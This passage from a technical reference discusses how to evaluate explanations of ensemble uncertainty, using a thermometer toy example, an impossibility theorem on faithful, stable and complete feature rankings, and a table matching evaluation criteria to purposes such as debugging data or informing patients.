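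For photographs, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye measured how similar the maps were before and after training on random labels, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average Integrated Gradients map had a similarity of 0.401 to the original, but the map of the spread had 0.894. They count this as a pass, but it looks more like a warning, since the spread map hardly changed even though the network had learned nothing useful. They don't compare two networks trained on the correct labels with different random seeds. A similarity of 0.99 between those networks' spread maps would mean that 0.894 is a real change, while 0.89 would mean that the map doesn't depend on what the network learned from the labels.

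A better check for uncertainty would change how much the models disagree while keeping their average prediction the same. An explanation that didn't change would be explaining the prediction rather than the uncertainty. In the thermometer example, the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) average (2, 2), and so do (3, 2) and (1, 2). For readings of 2 and 1, an attribution of the average prediction is (4, 2) for both pairs of models. The diag scores change from (4, 1) to (4, 0) because the second pair agrees about thermometer 2.

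### Criteria that can't all hold

Better metrics wouldn't remove every conflict, because some criteria exclude one another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can have all of these properties when features are collinear, meaning that they are correlated and can stand in for one another:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
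- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair of features and allows no ties. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of conservation.)

The thermometers illustrate the proof. When both thermometers read 1, the attributions for model A are 3 for thermometer 1 and 1 for thermometer 2, and those for model B are the reverse. A complete ranking must put one thermometer first, say thermometer 1. A stable ranking then puts thermometer 1 first for model B too, which is unfaithful to model B.

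The argument assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, some model ranks the first higher and another model ranks the second higher. This is called the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues argue that it is inevitable if the features play symmetrical roles in the data and training is random and favors neither feature. It may not hold if the features are uncorrelated or training always produces the same model.

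The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that they are common. If the average gap between two features' attributions is twice its standard deviation across retrained models, the order reverses in only about 2% of models. The conflict concerns stability across models, so a deterministic explanation of one fixed model can still be faithful, repeatable and complete.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over many models and reporting ties. In their simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversed pairs from 18.7% to 3.7%. Averaging doesn't help when different attribution methods give conflicting results for the same model, which is also common. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

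The theorem is about attributions of predictions. It extends to explanations of ensemble variance only if two equally good ensembles can give opposite rankings of the features' contributions to the uncertainty. This can't happen with the two thermometers, because the weights always sum to 4, so models that disagree about one weight disagree equally about the other. For readings of 2 and 1, diag gives thermometer 1 four times the score of thermometer 2 in every ensemble whose models disagree about the weights. The correlation that reverses the attributions of predictions therefore doesn't change this ranking.

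A third identical thermometer brings the conflict back. Suppose all three read 1 and the weights still sum to 4:

| Ensemble | Weights of its two models | Diag scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Second | (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 3) | (1, 0, 1) |

The ensembles rank thermometers 2 and 3 in opposite orders, so the proof now works with "ensemble" in place of "model". If training treats the thermometers alike, their scores will converge as the ensembles grow, and they should be ranked as tied. Feature flipping and RRI both need a strict order, so the tester must break such ties arbitrarily. It would be better to flip tied features together, or to average the score over all their possible orders.

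### Criteria for different purposes

In Schiller and colleagues' framework diagram, each method ends up with one overall score. Such a score could hide a fatal fault. For example, a fixed list that ignores the model gets perfect marks on three of their eight metrics. It makes more sense to decide what the explanation is for and require good results on the criteria that matter for that purpose. The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and its priorities are a matter of judgement.

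| Purpose | Criteria that matter most | Test that should decide | Criteria that matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging training data | Separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, finds the source, and gives similar results with a retrained ensemble | Collect the data the explanation suggests and check whether uncertainty and errors fall more than with randomly chosen data | Brevity |
| Deferring to a human | Is faithful for the most uncertain inputs, names the same top few features in every run, and leads to appropriate reliance | Compare the decisions of people who see the explanation with those of people who see only the uncertainty score | Agreement between retrained ensembles |
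| Informing a patient | Is easy to understand, faithful about the main cause, and points to a remedy that works | Ask patients what they think their risk is and what they plan to do next, then check whether the remedy resolved the doubt | Exact shares and a full ranking of features |
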